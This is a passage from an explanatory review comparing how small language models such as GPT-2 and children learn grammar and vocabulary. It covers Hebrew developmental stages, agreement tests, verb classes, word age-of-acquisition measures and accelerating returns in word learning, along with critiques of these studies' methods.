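Feng and colleagues changed the order of the training material and looked at the final result. This leaves open whether the models also learned things in a different order. A model could reach the same scores whether it learned verbs or agreement first.

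In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) tracked GPT-2 models as they learned from four kinds of English: speech to children, conversations between adults, a mixture of written texts, and Wikipedia. Each training set had 10 million tokens, and the models went through it 20 times. Sentences averaged under 5 words in the speech to children, 9 in the adult conversations and about 20 in the two written sets.

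To test verb meaning, the researchers made minimal pairs by replacing the verb in a sentence with another of similar frequency. For example, they changed "sit" to "try" in "You can sit out here by me on the other stool". The grammar test covered subject-verb agreement, for example by pairing "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" with "The painters in front of the waiter enjoys". They adjusted the words in this test to each training set so that none were unusually rare in it.

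The models improved on verb meaning first with all four kinds of text, while their scores on agreement stayed close to chance. The gap was largest for models trained on speech to children, which got nearly 80% right on verbs but less than 60% on agreement after one pass through the text. Models trained on written text largely closed the gap after about three passes, but those trained on speech to children never did. The results for adult conversation were in between.

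So the order was the same across the four kinds of text, but the length of the delay depended on the data. It may also depend on the tests. In one test, knowing only that "sit" and "stool" often occur together is enough to choose the right verb, while the agreement test has a second noun between the subject and the verb. Very short sentences offer little practice with such constructions, which could explain why the delay was longest for speech to children.

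The researchers then trained models on sentences with their words in random order. Accuracy on verbs fell from 92.9% to about 80% for models trained on speech to children. Guessing would score 50%, so these models kept about 70% of their original advantage over chance. Models can therefore learn much of what the test counts as verb meaning without word order, which makes it less surprising that they learn it before agreement.

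Scrambling lowered accuracy more in models trained on written text, but it affected models trained on adult conversation about as much as those trained on speech to children. Padovani and colleagues therefore attribute the robustness to spoken language in general. When they kept the word order but replaced many of the words around the verb, accuracy fell less than with scrambling. They conclude that the models rely more on syntax than on which words occur together. But the comparison is uneven, because the replacement changed only 10% of the words in speech to children and about a quarter in written text, while scrambling can move almost every word in a sentence.

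Other orders of learning have also survived changes to the training. Models with different architectures, trained on different collections of text, learned the statistics of single words before those of longer runs. In BERT, grammar scores rose after grammatical attention developed, even when the researchers shifted the timing. The first order probably persists because of something all ordinary English text has in common, while the second seems to persist because the rise in grammar scores depends on grammatical attention.

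In some cases, the order in which a network learns things depends on frequencies in its training data. This is why McClelland's balance-scale network learned to use weight before distance, and why Saxe and colleagues' linear network learned broad distinctions before fine ones. Such an order can match a child's only if the model's text and the child's experience have similar frequencies. Researchers could test whether frequency also explains the order in which models learn grammatical constructions. They could make nested clauses as common as simple sentences in a model's training text and see whether the model still learns them later.

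## Grammar in children and in models

Models that differ only in their random seed learn grammar in much the same order. To compare this order with children's, researchers need a list of grammatical structures in the order children begin to use them. Linguists have drawn up such a list for Hebrew.

### The order in Hebrew-speaking children

*Stages rather than ages in the acquisition of movement structures* (Friedmann and Reznick, 2021) analysed the everyday speech of 56 children aged 18 months to six years, with one sample per child. (Evanson and colleagues, who later used these data, give the number as 54.) *Growing trees* (Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi, 2021) examined more structures in the same samples and proposed three stages covering eleven structures.

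| Stage | Structures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences; verbs such as "fall" with the subject before them; the same verbs with the subject after them | The boy sang |
| 2 | Questions with "who" or "what"; questions with "where", "when" or "how"; yes/no questions; sentences that open with an adverb | Now I will take this fish |
| 3 | "Why" questions; relative clauses; sentences that open with the object; full clauses inside other clauses | Here is the gorilla that you found |

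The researchers credited a child with a structure if it occurred at least once in the sample. Six samples contained none of the main structures, 7 contained only simple sentences, 9 also contained "who" or "what" questions, and 34 reached stage 3. Only one child didn't follow this order, using relative clauses but no questions. Age was a poor guide to a child's stage. One child had reached stage 2 at 18 months, while another was still in stage 1 at 26 months.

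A single sample can miss a rare structure. If a child uses a relative clause in one of every 100 utterances, the chance that a sample of 150 utterances contains none is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. Children will therefore tend to seem to learn rare structures later than they actually do.

Two other sources of evidence suggest that the order is real. Friedmann and Reznick asked 60 other children to repeat 80 sentences each. Every child who could repeat relative clauses could also repeat simple sentences, while 21 children could repeat only the simple ones. This task didn't include questions, but researchers had recorded two more children 114 and 79 times, and both began asking questions before they used relative clauses.

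Brainerd's objection about addition and multiplication applies to part of this order. A clause inside another clause is still a clause, so stage 1 could hardly come after stage 3. But a relative clause doesn't contain a question, so the definitions don't require questions to come before relative clauses.

Friedmann and colleagues explain the order with the tree diagrams that linguists use for sentences. The verb and its nouns are at the bottom of the tree, and tense is above them. Question words are higher, and above those are topics and words such as "that", which attach a clause to a larger one. On their account, the tree grows upwards in the child's mind on a biological timetable. They argue that "why" occupies a higher position in Hebrew than "what" or "where", which would explain why children ask "why" later.

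Other linguists disagree about the timetable. Bosch (2025) reports that Brazilian Portuguese data also support the growing tree, but describes a rival account in which the top of the tree develops early. Bosch and Biberauer mention another, in which children have access to the detailed upper structure from the start.

Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026), in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, compared such accounts using a statistical learner instead of a neural network. They gave it the rules of English grammar in stages, and it used 126,152 sentences of speech to children to estimate how often each rule applies. They scored how well it divided sentences into phrases, where 1 is perfect. The learner averaged 0.806 when it received the rules from the bottom of the syntax tree upwards, 0.799 when it had them all from the start,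 and 0.795 when it received rules for the top of the tree early. The bottom-up order may help a little, but the differences are tiny. Because the researchers imposed the stages, the experiment can't show whether a learner would go through them unaided.

Researchers can use language models to study that question because the models' networks don't mature. If a model learned the structures in the same order as children, that would show the order can arise without a biological timetable, although children might still have one.

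### Three structures in 48 models

Evanson and colleagues made this comparison with their 48 GPT-2 models, which they trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the models 96 tests of grammar and meaning, mostly from BLiMP. All the models finished training above chance on 64 of them. For each model, the researchers ranked these 64 tests by the training step at which the model reached 90% of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.743. When the researchers shuffled the rankings 1,000 times, the average was never that high, which shows that the models learned to pass the tests in a similar order.

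Only three of the tests had a good counterpart among the children's structures, one for each stage. All three tested subject-verb agreement, in simple sentences, in questions, and across a relative clause, as in "The boy that the girls greet sings". The researchers counted a test as learned once accuracy passed 55%. By this measure, 46 of the 48 models learned the three in the same order as the children.

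Three structures can come in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this result by chance at (1/6)⁴⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁶. That calculation treats each model as an independent confirmation, but all 48 had the same design and learned from the same text. If something about GPT-2 or Wikipedia produces a certain order, nearly every random seed will lead to that order, whether or not children follow it. The 46 models are therefore good evidence that the order is stable, but they count as roughly one match with children, which had a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance.

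The match also depends on how the researchers defined learning. When they used 90% of final accuracy instead of the 55% mark, agreement in simple sentences was among the last things the models learned, and a test of long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that the 90% measure is unreliable for tests with low final scores. A model that ends at 58% on a test reaches 90% of that score at 52.2%, which it could do by luck, while a model that ends at 95% has to reach 85.5%. This is a reasonable defence, but a fixed mark can make a ranking by difficulty look like a sequence, as with the 91 tasks.

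### What the models had actually learned

A model can get many of these sentences right by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. This shortcut works for "The boy that the girl greets sings" but not for "The boy that the girls greet sings". Suppose a model gets 85% right when the nearest noun matches the subject in number and 35% when it doesn't. With equally many sentences of each kind, it averages 60% and passes the 55% mark.

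Evanson and colleagues separated the two kinds of sentence and found that the models never rose above chance on relative clauses with a misleading noun. A shortcut had apparently helped them pass the stage 3 test. For stage 2, the researchers tested a different construction, as in "The cat of the ladies is hungry", and the models barely reached chance when the noun was misleading. The researchers still conclude that the models learned the syntax of the first two stages, which seems to overstate the evidence for the second.

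The models also had a bias towards plural verbs. Early in training, accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one. The models overcame this bias in simple sentences but not in the harder ones.

A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of the misleading sentences right, so the failure isn't inherent to the design. But Evanson and colleagues tested that model only after it was fully trained. The hardest structure came last for the models they followed during training only because those models never learned it.

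Another problem with the stage 3 pairing is that the models' test corresponds to a much later achievement than the one the researchers recorded in the children. A child enters stage 3 by saying something like "Here is the gorilla that you found", where the relative clause comes at the end and has a pronoun as its subject. The models' test put the relative clause in the middle of the sentence, with a full noun inside it. Friedmann and Reznick found no relative clause, question or fronted object in which one full noun had moved across another in this way before the age of five years and eight months. According to earlier research that Friedmann and colleagues cite, Hebrew-speaking children master such clauses in the middle of a sentence only at about 10 or 11. The order of the stages still holds, since children master these clauses after they start asking questions.

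Children and models are also hard to compare on questions. A child who asks "What sound does a cow make?" has formed a question, but the models only had to choose the right verb form within one, which is poor evidence that they could form one themselves. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat chance on tests of forming questions. Several studies indicate that children's syntax is adult-like by the age of five, after they have heard about 50 million words. But the GPT-2 tests focus on constructions for which children supposedly hear too little evidence, so they are probably harder than a toddler's questions.

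### Whole classes or single verbs

Psychologists also disagree about whether children start with general patterns or with individual phrases they have heard.

On *abstraction-first* accounts, children form general categories early and use them to learn new words. Young children can understand a sentence with an invented verb from its structure alone. They also say things like "you can't happy me", which, like "goed", extends a pattern to a word it doesn't fit. On *exemplar-first* accounts, children store examples of what they hear and gradually form general patterns by comparing them. In support of this view, young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with, and they learn even basic word order slowly.

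Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for signs of each process in 450 checkpoints of a small GPT-2. They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both can be followed by "to the", but what comes next is usually a recipient for verbs of giving and a place for verbs of motion. They cut real sentences off after "the" and recorded the probability the model gave to every possible next word. They then averaged these probabilities across each verb's sentences to get one distribution per verb.

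To compare two distributions P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let M be the average of P and Q. Then

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

where the sums cover every possible next word x. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common.

In an invented example, the only possible words are "family" and "airport". The table gives the probability of "family" after each verb early in training.

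| Learner | give | sell | go | D(give, sell) | D(give, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Learns classes first | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Learns single verbs first | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A learner that starts with verb classes already distinguishes verbs of giving from verbs of motion, but treats "give" and "sell" alike. A learner that starts with single verbs has learned something about "give", but does not yet treat it as more similar to "sell" than to "go".

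GPT-2 resembled the learner that starts with classes. It began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion about 50 steps before it began to distinguish verbs within either class. Jian and Manning also compared verbs such as "meet" and "talk" with verbs such as "spray" and "load", all followed by "with the". Here, differences between the classes and within them appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs did not appear first in either comparison, but they then kept growing until the end of training.

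The training text might produce this result in any learner, including one that stores examples. To check, Jian and Manning built a simple exemplar model that counted the words occurring near each verb. With little data, its verbs differed from one another without forming clear classes, which emerged only later. The text alone therefore doesn't cause every learner to start with classes.

This rules out a very simple kind of exemplar learning, in which a learner only counts words and treats "family" and "public" as no more alike than "family" and "airport". But exemplar theories also allow for analogy, and a learner that recognised similar nouns might find the verb classes much sooner. GPT-2's behaviour may also have a more general explanation. Saxe and colleagues' linear network learned broad distinctions before fine ones. If verb classes are also a broad distinction in English text, a network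 could learn them first without any special tendency towards grammatical categories.

For theories of child development, the result is most useful for showing what is possible. Some abstraction-first theories hold that children are born with certain categories, or with links between grammatical positions and meanings. GPT-2 started with neither and still learned classes at least as early as single verbs, so early abstraction is not in itself evidence of innate grammar. Some exemplar theorists have cited language models as support for their view because such large networks could store enormous numbers of examples. Jian and Manning's results are evidence against that account of GPT-2, but they include no data from children, so they can't show which process children use.

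### The order of three distinctions

Jian and Manning applied the same measure to transitivity (whether a verb needs an object) and to relative clauses. The fragment "The person thinks that they sold the land to" needs a noun next, but "The person that they sold the land to" does not, because "the person" is already the buyer. A model that has learned about relative clauses should therefore make different predictions for the two.

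| Distinction | Example of the contrast | When predictions begin to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | "hadn't astounded" / "hadn't fallen" | Before step 100 |
| Verb classes | "gave … to the" / "went to the" | After step 100 |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "speak" | "The person that Optimus spoke with" / "The person thinks that Optimus spoke with" | Around step 950 |
| Relative clauses with verbs like "sell" | "The person that they sold the land to" / "The person thinks that they sold the land to" | Around step 1,900 |

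The order was the same in three runs with different seeds. Jian and Manning consider it consistent with children's development and with theories such as the growing tree, in which simpler structures must be in place before complex ones. But the order again covers only three items, and the Hebrew list has no entry for verb classes of this kind. The clear similarity between the two lists is that relative clauses come late.

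The gap between the two kinds of relative clause fits the growing tree account less well. On that account, a new layer should make relative clauses possible with any verb, but GPT-2 needed twice as many training steps for verbs like "sell" as for verbs like "speak". This may be partly because the sentences with "sell" contain an extra noun ("the land"), so the model has to connect words that are farther apart.

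### Parallel or sequential learning

Jian and Manning describe their model's learning as sequential, while Evanson and colleagues found parallel learning in theirs. Evanson and colleagues' models were already improving on 95% of the tests within the first 300 steps, including the tests they took longest to learn. Both studies used small GPT-2 models but trained them on different text.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. A model's accuracy on minimal pairs can change before it has learned any grammar. If it learns that plural verbs are more common, it will assign them higher probability in every context, and its scores on many tests will change at once. Divergence stays at zero in this case, because a model that has learned only word frequencies makes the same predictions after every context.

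Averaging can also hide that scores on some tests start improving late. Evanson and colleagues combined their 64 tests into three groups because the curves for single tests were noisy. If scores on the tests in a group begin to improve at different times, their average can rise steadily from the beginning.

Divergence has its own weakness, because it shows that predictions differ but not whether they differ in the right way. In the relative-clause experiment, the model's predictions for the two kinds of sentence diverged at the start of training, long before it could have learned the construction. The cause was the word "thinks", which appeared in only one kind. When Jian and Manning alternated it with eight other verbs, such as "believes" and "claims", the early difference shrank.

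The studies also use "sequential" in different senses. Evanson and colleagues call learning sequential only if simpler skills are mastered before a complex one begins to develop, while Jian and Manning mean just that skills begin at different times. In Jian and Manning's model, the difference between giving and motion verbs kept growing until step 3,000, but relative clauses with giving verbs had begun to emerge by about step 1,900. Because of this overlap, the learning isn't sequential by Evanson and colleagues' definition. The staggered starts also don't show that learning relative clauses depended on learning the verb classes.

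### Separating frequency from complexity

Both studies acknowledge that the order might simply reflect how common each structure is. Simple sentences are much more common than nested ones and take fewer operations to build, so either factor could explain why they are learned first. Evanson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned rarer constructions later but from fewer examples, which suggests that frequency affects the timing but doesn't fully determine it.

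The same problem affects the child data. Friedmann and colleagues argue that rarity isn't the reason children start asking "why" questions late, since children ask them constantly once they start. One child, aged two years and eleven months, asked 64 in a single recording. But how often a child uses a structure after learning it doesn't show how often she heard it beforehand.

With a model, researchers can change the frequencies. The best structures to compare are questions and relative clauses, because neither contains the other. If researchers added nested clauses to compare them with simple ones, they would be adding more simple clauses at the same time. They could train models from scratch on three versions of a text, as in this invented design:

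| Version of the text | Questions per 1,000 sentences | Relative clauses per 1,000 sentences | Learned first if frequency decides | Learned first if complexity decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 10 | Questions | Questions |
| Equal | 30 | 30 | Neither | Questions |
| Reversed | 10 | 50 | Relative clauses | Questions |

The sentences would need similar words and lengths in every version, and each version would need several runs with different random seeds. The tests should include misleading nouns, so that a model can't pass them by using a shortcut instead of grammar. If questions still came first in the reversed text but by a smaller margin, both factors would be having an effect.

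Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a similar method in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* to study how models come to avoid sentences such as "She donated the library the books", when the usual form is "donated the books to the library". They compared verbs of equal overall frequency, then trained finished models further on text in which they had changed how often the usual form occurred. The models' preferences shifted as predicted, which shows that researchers can change the frequency of a construction and measure the effect. Because the models had already finished pretraining, the experiment doesn't show the order in which they learned anything.

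Even a clear result from models would apply to children only if frequency had the same effect on the order in which children learn grammatical structures. Researchers can't control what a child hears, but they could measure how often she hears a structure before she starts using it, and compare languages or families where the frequencies differ. If frequency determines the order, children who hear many relative clauses and few questions should produce relative clauses unusually early, perhaps before they ask questions. On the growing-tree account, these children should still ask questions first.

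## Vocabulary growth in children and in models

Evanson and colleagues could match only three of their models' grammar tests with structures that children learn, and three items often end up in the same order by chance. Vocabulary allows a much larger comparison, because psychologists have recorded when children begin to say several hundred words.

### Dating a child's first words

Most of these records come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist of common early words on which parents mark the ones their child says. Some families fill it in repeatedly, such as those described in *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), who did so about every three months. An open archive called Wordbank collects completed checklists from many studies and several languages.

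A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children say it. To find it, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the share of children who say the word at each age:

log odds of saying the word = b₀ + b₁ × age

The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, so the age of acquisition is −b₀/b₁. If b₀ is −6 and b₁ is 0.3 per month, half the children say the word at 20 months and 77% say it at 24 months.

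This age describes a group of children, and any one child may be months earlier or later. It also depends on what parents notice, and a child may understand a word long before saying it.

### What makes a word early or late

Chang and Bergen were the first to calculate ages of acquisition for language models and compare them with children's. They used the four networks whose predictions of "lollipop" they had seen get worse before improving. GPT-2 and an LSTM predict a word from the words before it, while BERT and a bidirectional LSTM also use the words after it.

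The comparison covered 611 of the 651 words on the checklist, excluding those the software split into pieces. For each word, Chang and Bergen took up to 512 sentences that contained it and recorded the model's average surprisal at about 200 checkpoints. They counted the word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. One model's surprisal for the word "for" started at 14.9 bits and eventually fell to 4.4, so the threshold was 9.65 bits.

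They then tested which properties of a word predicted when models and children learned it. The effects below the first row are adjusted for the other properties.

| Property | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, used alone | Explains about 1% of the variation | Explains 91% to 94% |
| Concreteness | Concrete words come earlier | No significant effect |
| Length of the word | Short words come earlier | Long words come earlier |
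| Length of the sentences around it | Words in long sentences come later | The same, except in the one-directional LSTM |
| Type of word | Nouns first, function words last | Nouns and function words late in the one-directional models, no significant effect in the others |

Children's first words included "mommy", "ball" and "woof", while the models' included "the", "of" and "was". "Yum" was among the first words for children and among the last for the models.

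Some of this contrast comes from the models' training text, books and Wikipedia, where "popsicle" and "kitty" are rarer than in a home with a toddler. The checklist words' frequencies in that text correlated at 0.78 with their frequencies in speech to children. But Chang and Bergen used word frequencies from each learner's own input, so the difference in text doesn't explain why frequency predicted the models' learning order so much better than the children's.

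The way Chang and Bergen measured learning probably explains part of the strength of the frequency effect. "For" makes up about one word in 100, so during the early phase when predictions follow word frequency, a model gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits. That is well below the mark of 9.65, so the model counts as having learned "for" before it can predict where the word belongs. It reaches the mark for a rare word only once it can use context. Chang and Bergen tried other marks, from 10% to 90% of the way down, and nearly all the effects kept the same direction, but that doesn't show how much the strength of the frequency effect depends on the measure.

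The figure of 1% for children is also easy to misread, because frequency can matter within each type of word even when it shows no correlation with age across all words. In an invented example, children hear one noun 10 times a month and first say it at 24 months, and hear another 100 times a month and first say it at 14 months. They hear one function word 100 times a month and first say it at 34 months, and hear another 1,000 times a month and first say it at 24 months. Within each type, children say the more common word ten months earlier. But across all four words, the correlation between age and the logarithm of frequency is zero, because the function words are more common and harder to learn.

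Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, found that frequency alone explained 0.4% of the variation in children's learning of 262 words. Adding frequency to concreteness, word type and the other properties raised the share explained from 36% to 42%. Frequency does help children, though much less than it helps models.

The results for concreteness and nouns are harder to attribute to the measure. Children can see and touch a ball, and they may also find names for objects easier to learn than names for actions. If children learned nouns early because English sentences make them easy to predict, the one-directional models should have learned them early too. But the cause may not be the same in every language. In some studies, children learning Korean or Mandarin acquired verbs before nouns, though the result seems to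 depend on the situation and on how researchers measure vocabulary.

### Predicting children's order from a model's order

Models and children could learn words in a roughly similar order even if these properties affected them differently. Ficarra and colleagues compared the orders directly and also addressed a weakness in Chang and Bergen's measure. Knowing a word includes knowing where it doesn't belong, but a model that gave "ball" a high probability everywhere would still score well on sentences that contain it.

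Ficarra and colleagues therefore used nine measures, three for each of three sets of contexts. The sets were contexts in which the word appears, contexts in which it doesn't, and both together. For each set, they calculated the word's surprisal in real text, its surprisal with contexts weighted by the model's own probabilities, and the distance between the model's predictions and those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1. Some of the resulting curves rose and fell during training, so a halfway mark made no sense. The researchers instead dated a word's acquisition to the point where its curve settled.

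GPT-2 models were trained on three collections of text with about 600 million, 100 million and 29 million words, the smallest containing only speech to children. Across 27 combinations of measure and text, the correlation between the order in which models learned words and the order in which children did was never above 0.31, and it was sometimes negative. A correlation of 0.31 means that one order accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the other. The models trained on speech to children matched children's order no better than the other models did, although their smaller training set makes that comparison uneven.

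Some of the nine measures are poor ways to tell when learning happened, since many of their curves never settled. They also often disagreed with each other, and a very noisy measure can't correlate strongly with anything. Still, the more stable measures gave no better match.

An earlier result appears to contradict this. As Ficarra and colleagues report, Portelance and colleagues (2023) found that surprisal from language models improved predictions of when children learn words. But that study used the surprisal of fully trained models, which measures how predictable a word is in its usual contexts. The models may have learned in a completely different way from children. The organisers of a competition for models trained on small amounts of text later adopted this prediction task. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the task converts a model's surprisals into ages in months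 and measures how far these are, on average, from the ages at which children learn the words. A good score is evidence that predictability matters to children's word learning, but a model can get one without learning words in the same order as children.

*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, gives a reason to be careful even with that use. Surprisal predicts how long adults take to read a word because adults already have expectations about what comes next. A toddler is still building those expectations, so how many times she has heard a word may matter more than how predictable an adult would find it.

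In October 2026, Feng and Frank ran a stricter test of learning order in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models on amounts of language closer to what a child hears, including transcripts from cameras that young children wore at home. They first predicted the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word type, and then added the order in which a model had learned the words as another predictor.

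They judged whether this helped using the Akaike information criterion, which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra predictor. They had decided in advance to require a fall of more than 2 points as evidence of improvement, but the score rose by 0.66. With the other properties held constant, the models' order correlated only at −0.085 with the children's, so words the models learned late tended, if anything, to come slightly earlier in children.

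Feng and Frank's second test concerned 20 individual children. A model trained on the language around one child was slightly better at identifying which words that child could say. The advantage was about 2.3 percentage points in the chance of ranking a word the child says above one she doesn't. But word counts alone gave an advantage of 3.0 points, and once they took frequency into account, the model's advantage reversed. These training sets were small, with at most 4.67 million words of real home speech, so the models had limited opportunity to learn anything beyond frequency. But the result agrees with results from much larger training sets.

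The models therefore did not learn words in the same order as children, and this comparison used far more items than the grammar comparison could.

### Accelerating returns

A model and a child could also differ in how their learning speeds up. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) asks whether a learner gets more out of later hours of speech than earlier ones.

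Frank starts with a simple model in which each word is a bucket, and a drop falls into it each time the child hears the word. The child has learned the word when the bucket is full. If the drops stay the same size, learning is proportional to experience, but if they grow as the child gets older, the same experience teaches an older child more.

The formula gives each child an ability and each word a difficulty:

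log odds that the child says the word = ability − difficulty

ability = ξ + κ × log(age / 18 months) + constant

Here ξ is the child's ability level at 18 months, apart from the constant, and κ (kappa) measures how fast that ability grows. The logarithms are natural. Exponentiating both sides shows that the odds of saying any given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. Doubling the age therefore multiplies the odds by 2^κ, which is 2 if κ is 1 and about 1,550 if κ is 10.6.

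The table follows an invented word that a child has a 1% chance of saying at 12 months.

| Age in months | Chance if κ = 1 | Chance if κ = 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 18 | 1.5% | 43% |
| 21 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 24 | 2.0% | 94% |

With κ at 1, the child would have an even chance of saying this word at about the age of 100.

Estimating κ takes more than one checklist per child, because a large vocabulary at 20 months could come from a high starting level or from fast growth. Frank therefore used data from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months whose parents had filled in the checklist at least three times. Three of the five datasets were in American English, one was in Norwegian and one was in Japanese. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the formula fitted the data much worse and gave ages of acquisition from 5 months to 21 years,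 although no child was older than 36 months.

The estimates for individual children are less certain than the averages. Children seemed to differ a great deal in κ, but three or four checklists are too few to measure one child's value. In 92% of cases for Norwegian children with five earlier checklists, a κ shared by all the children predicted the next checklist better than a κ of 1 did.

Age measures experience only if children hear about the same amount of speech each month. Frank checked this in four sets of home recordings, found no significant change in words per hour with age, and puts the average at about 560,000 words a month. Multiplying this average by a word's age of acquisition in months and its frequency in speech to children gives an estimate of how often a child has heard the word by that age. Children need fewer encounters to learn the nouns they acquire later. This relation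 explains 38% of the variation among nouns, but only 7% among verbs and 3% among descriptive words.

### The same calculation for models

Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For 609 words on the checklist, he followed surprisal as training went on. At any point, some part of a word's total improvement has happened and the rest is still to come. The model's κ describes how the ratio of the two grows with the amount of text:

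improvement so far / improvement still to come ∝ (amount of text)^κ

Suppose a fifth of the improvement on a word has happened after a million words, so the ratio of improvement made to improvement remaining is 1 to 4. If κ is 1, the ratio after two million words is 2 to 4, so a third of the improvement has happened. If κ were 10.6, over 99% would have happened.

The median κ across words was 1.16, and the middle half of the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46. The same method gave similar values for Chang and Bergen's four networks, which were trained on written text.

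The model in the single run went through the same text 20 times, so its later checkpoints don't show the effect of new text. Frank therefore also trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words. Vocabulary growth again showed no sign of acceleration. This second series doesn't follow one model as it learns, because each model started from random weights, but each had reached its best performance for the amount of text it was given.

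A calculation for the whole vocabulary gave the same picture. The models' average loss on the checklist words followed the curve

loss = 2.94 + 312 / (number of words)^0.32

where the loss is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The 2.94 is the part that no amount of text would remove. Each doubling of the text removes about 20% of whatever lies above it, and this share is the same at the beginning and the end. In children, the corresponding share increased with age. Part of the increase is an effect of the formula, which would produce some rise even for a learner with a κ of 1.

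### Why children might speed up

The first of the two main candidate explanations Frank discusses is maturation. During the first three years, children's memory improves and they process speech faster. A child who quickly recognises the familiar words in a sentence has more time for the unfamiliar one. A standard language model has no counterpart to this maturation.

Children learn how to learn words. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to an unfamiliar tool can guess that a new word refers to the tool. Children also use grammar, since the nouns around an unknown verb give clues to its meaning, and they try to work out what the speaker means. They pick up general patterns too, such as that objects with the same name usually have similar shapes.

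The two are difficult to separate because both develop with age. Simulations by Mitchell and McMurray (2009), which Frank cites, also raise a theoretical doubt about one version of the second. In them, each word a learner knew made the next ones easier to learn. This changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth, but it could not create acceleration that the mix of easy and hard words didn't already produce. The simulations modeled help between words very simply, so they don't rule out an effect of better inference.

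Changes in what children hear seem less likely to be the cause. The amount of speech they hear stays roughly constant, and Frank reports that parents don't usually tune their language closely to the child's level. Models also did no better when trained on child-directed speech in order of the child's age. But Frank leaves open the possibility that conversations become richer in ways that word counts don't measure.

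### Whether the two kappas are comparable

Frank's paper is a single-author preprint. Its data, code and trained models are public, so others can easily check it, but for now the central numbers come from one analysis.

The child data also record which words children say rather than which words they understand. If a toddler gets better at pronouncing words, her parents will tick many new words at once, including some she has understood for months. This would raise κ even if she learned no more from each encounter with a word than before. Frank acknowledges the problem and recommends linking the formula to direct tests of vocabulary. He used reports of speaking because they cover a wider age range and are more reliable than parents' reports of what a child understands.

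It is also doubtful whether 10.6 and 1.16 are on the same scale. Frank addressed one version of this worry by fitting the same type of curve he had fitted to the models' surprisal to the share of children who did not yet say each word. The typical κ was between 6.3 and 10.2 before he corrected for averaging over many children, and between 10.4 and 13.8 afterwards, so the choice of curve doesn't explain the gap.

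But the curve still describes different things, because a child either says a word or doesn't, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. In the picture of buckets and drops, this means that a child's curve can be steep even if the drops never change size. Suppose a child says a word after 40 useful encounters with it, which come at random at a constant average rate of 2.2 a month and all count the same. The chance that she has had 40 of them is 0.8% at 12 months and 97% at 24 months. Her odds of saying the word grow about 4,000 times over that year, which corresponds to a κ of about 12.

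A high κ is therefore weak evidence that children learn more from each encounter. Frank notes a related problem, which is that the scale of κ can shift when he lets some words separate children more sharply than others. Models' vocabulary growth might also look much steeper if researchers scored models as parents score children. Runs that differ only in seed learn on similar schedules, so most would probably pass a fixed mark on a given word at nearly the same time.

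The falling number of encounters is more direct evidence, but it has a weakness too. The checklist contains words that toddlers commonly learn, so a rare word will be on it only if toddlers can learn it from few encounters. This selection would produce the same pattern without any acceleration. Frank found that κ barely changed when he used only the easier or only the harder words, but this doesn't settle whether selection explains the falling number of encounters.

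Hidaka (2013), in *A Computational Model Associating Learning Process, Word Attributes, and Age of Acquisition*, tried to distinguish the two explanations by the shape of each word's curve. One of his models required several encounters with a word, one let the rate of learning change, and one did both. The combined model most often fitted best for words learned at around 20 months, but the model with only a changing rate had overtaken it by 25 months. This supports the view that the way children learn really changes, though the evidence relies on small differences between curves.

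### Models that see

Frank's models were also small and learned only from text. A child often hears "ball" while looking at one, and a model's vocabulary growth might also speed up if it could do the same. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. Their models learned to match what people said with what the camera showed at the same moment.

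The researchers tested each word by showing a model four pictures and checking whether it chose the right one. With a vision system that had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images, the best model got 81.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Models whose vision systems learned only from the children's videos did much worse. Only about a tenth of the utterances were automatically rated as referring to something in view, and training on those alone raised the best score to 88.8%.

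The models could therefore learn many object names from a child's view of the world, but they improved much more gradually than children. One-year-olds recognise few of the words in the test, even though they have been awake for longer than the models' videos last. During their second year, they quickly overtake the models. This comparison avoids some of the problems with κ because it expresses both results as a share of words correct. However, the researchers had to estimate the toddlers' scores from Wordbank instead of testing them. In a harder picture test that children aged 5 to 12 took themselves, the children again improved more steeply than the models, but many of the test words never occurred in the models' training data.

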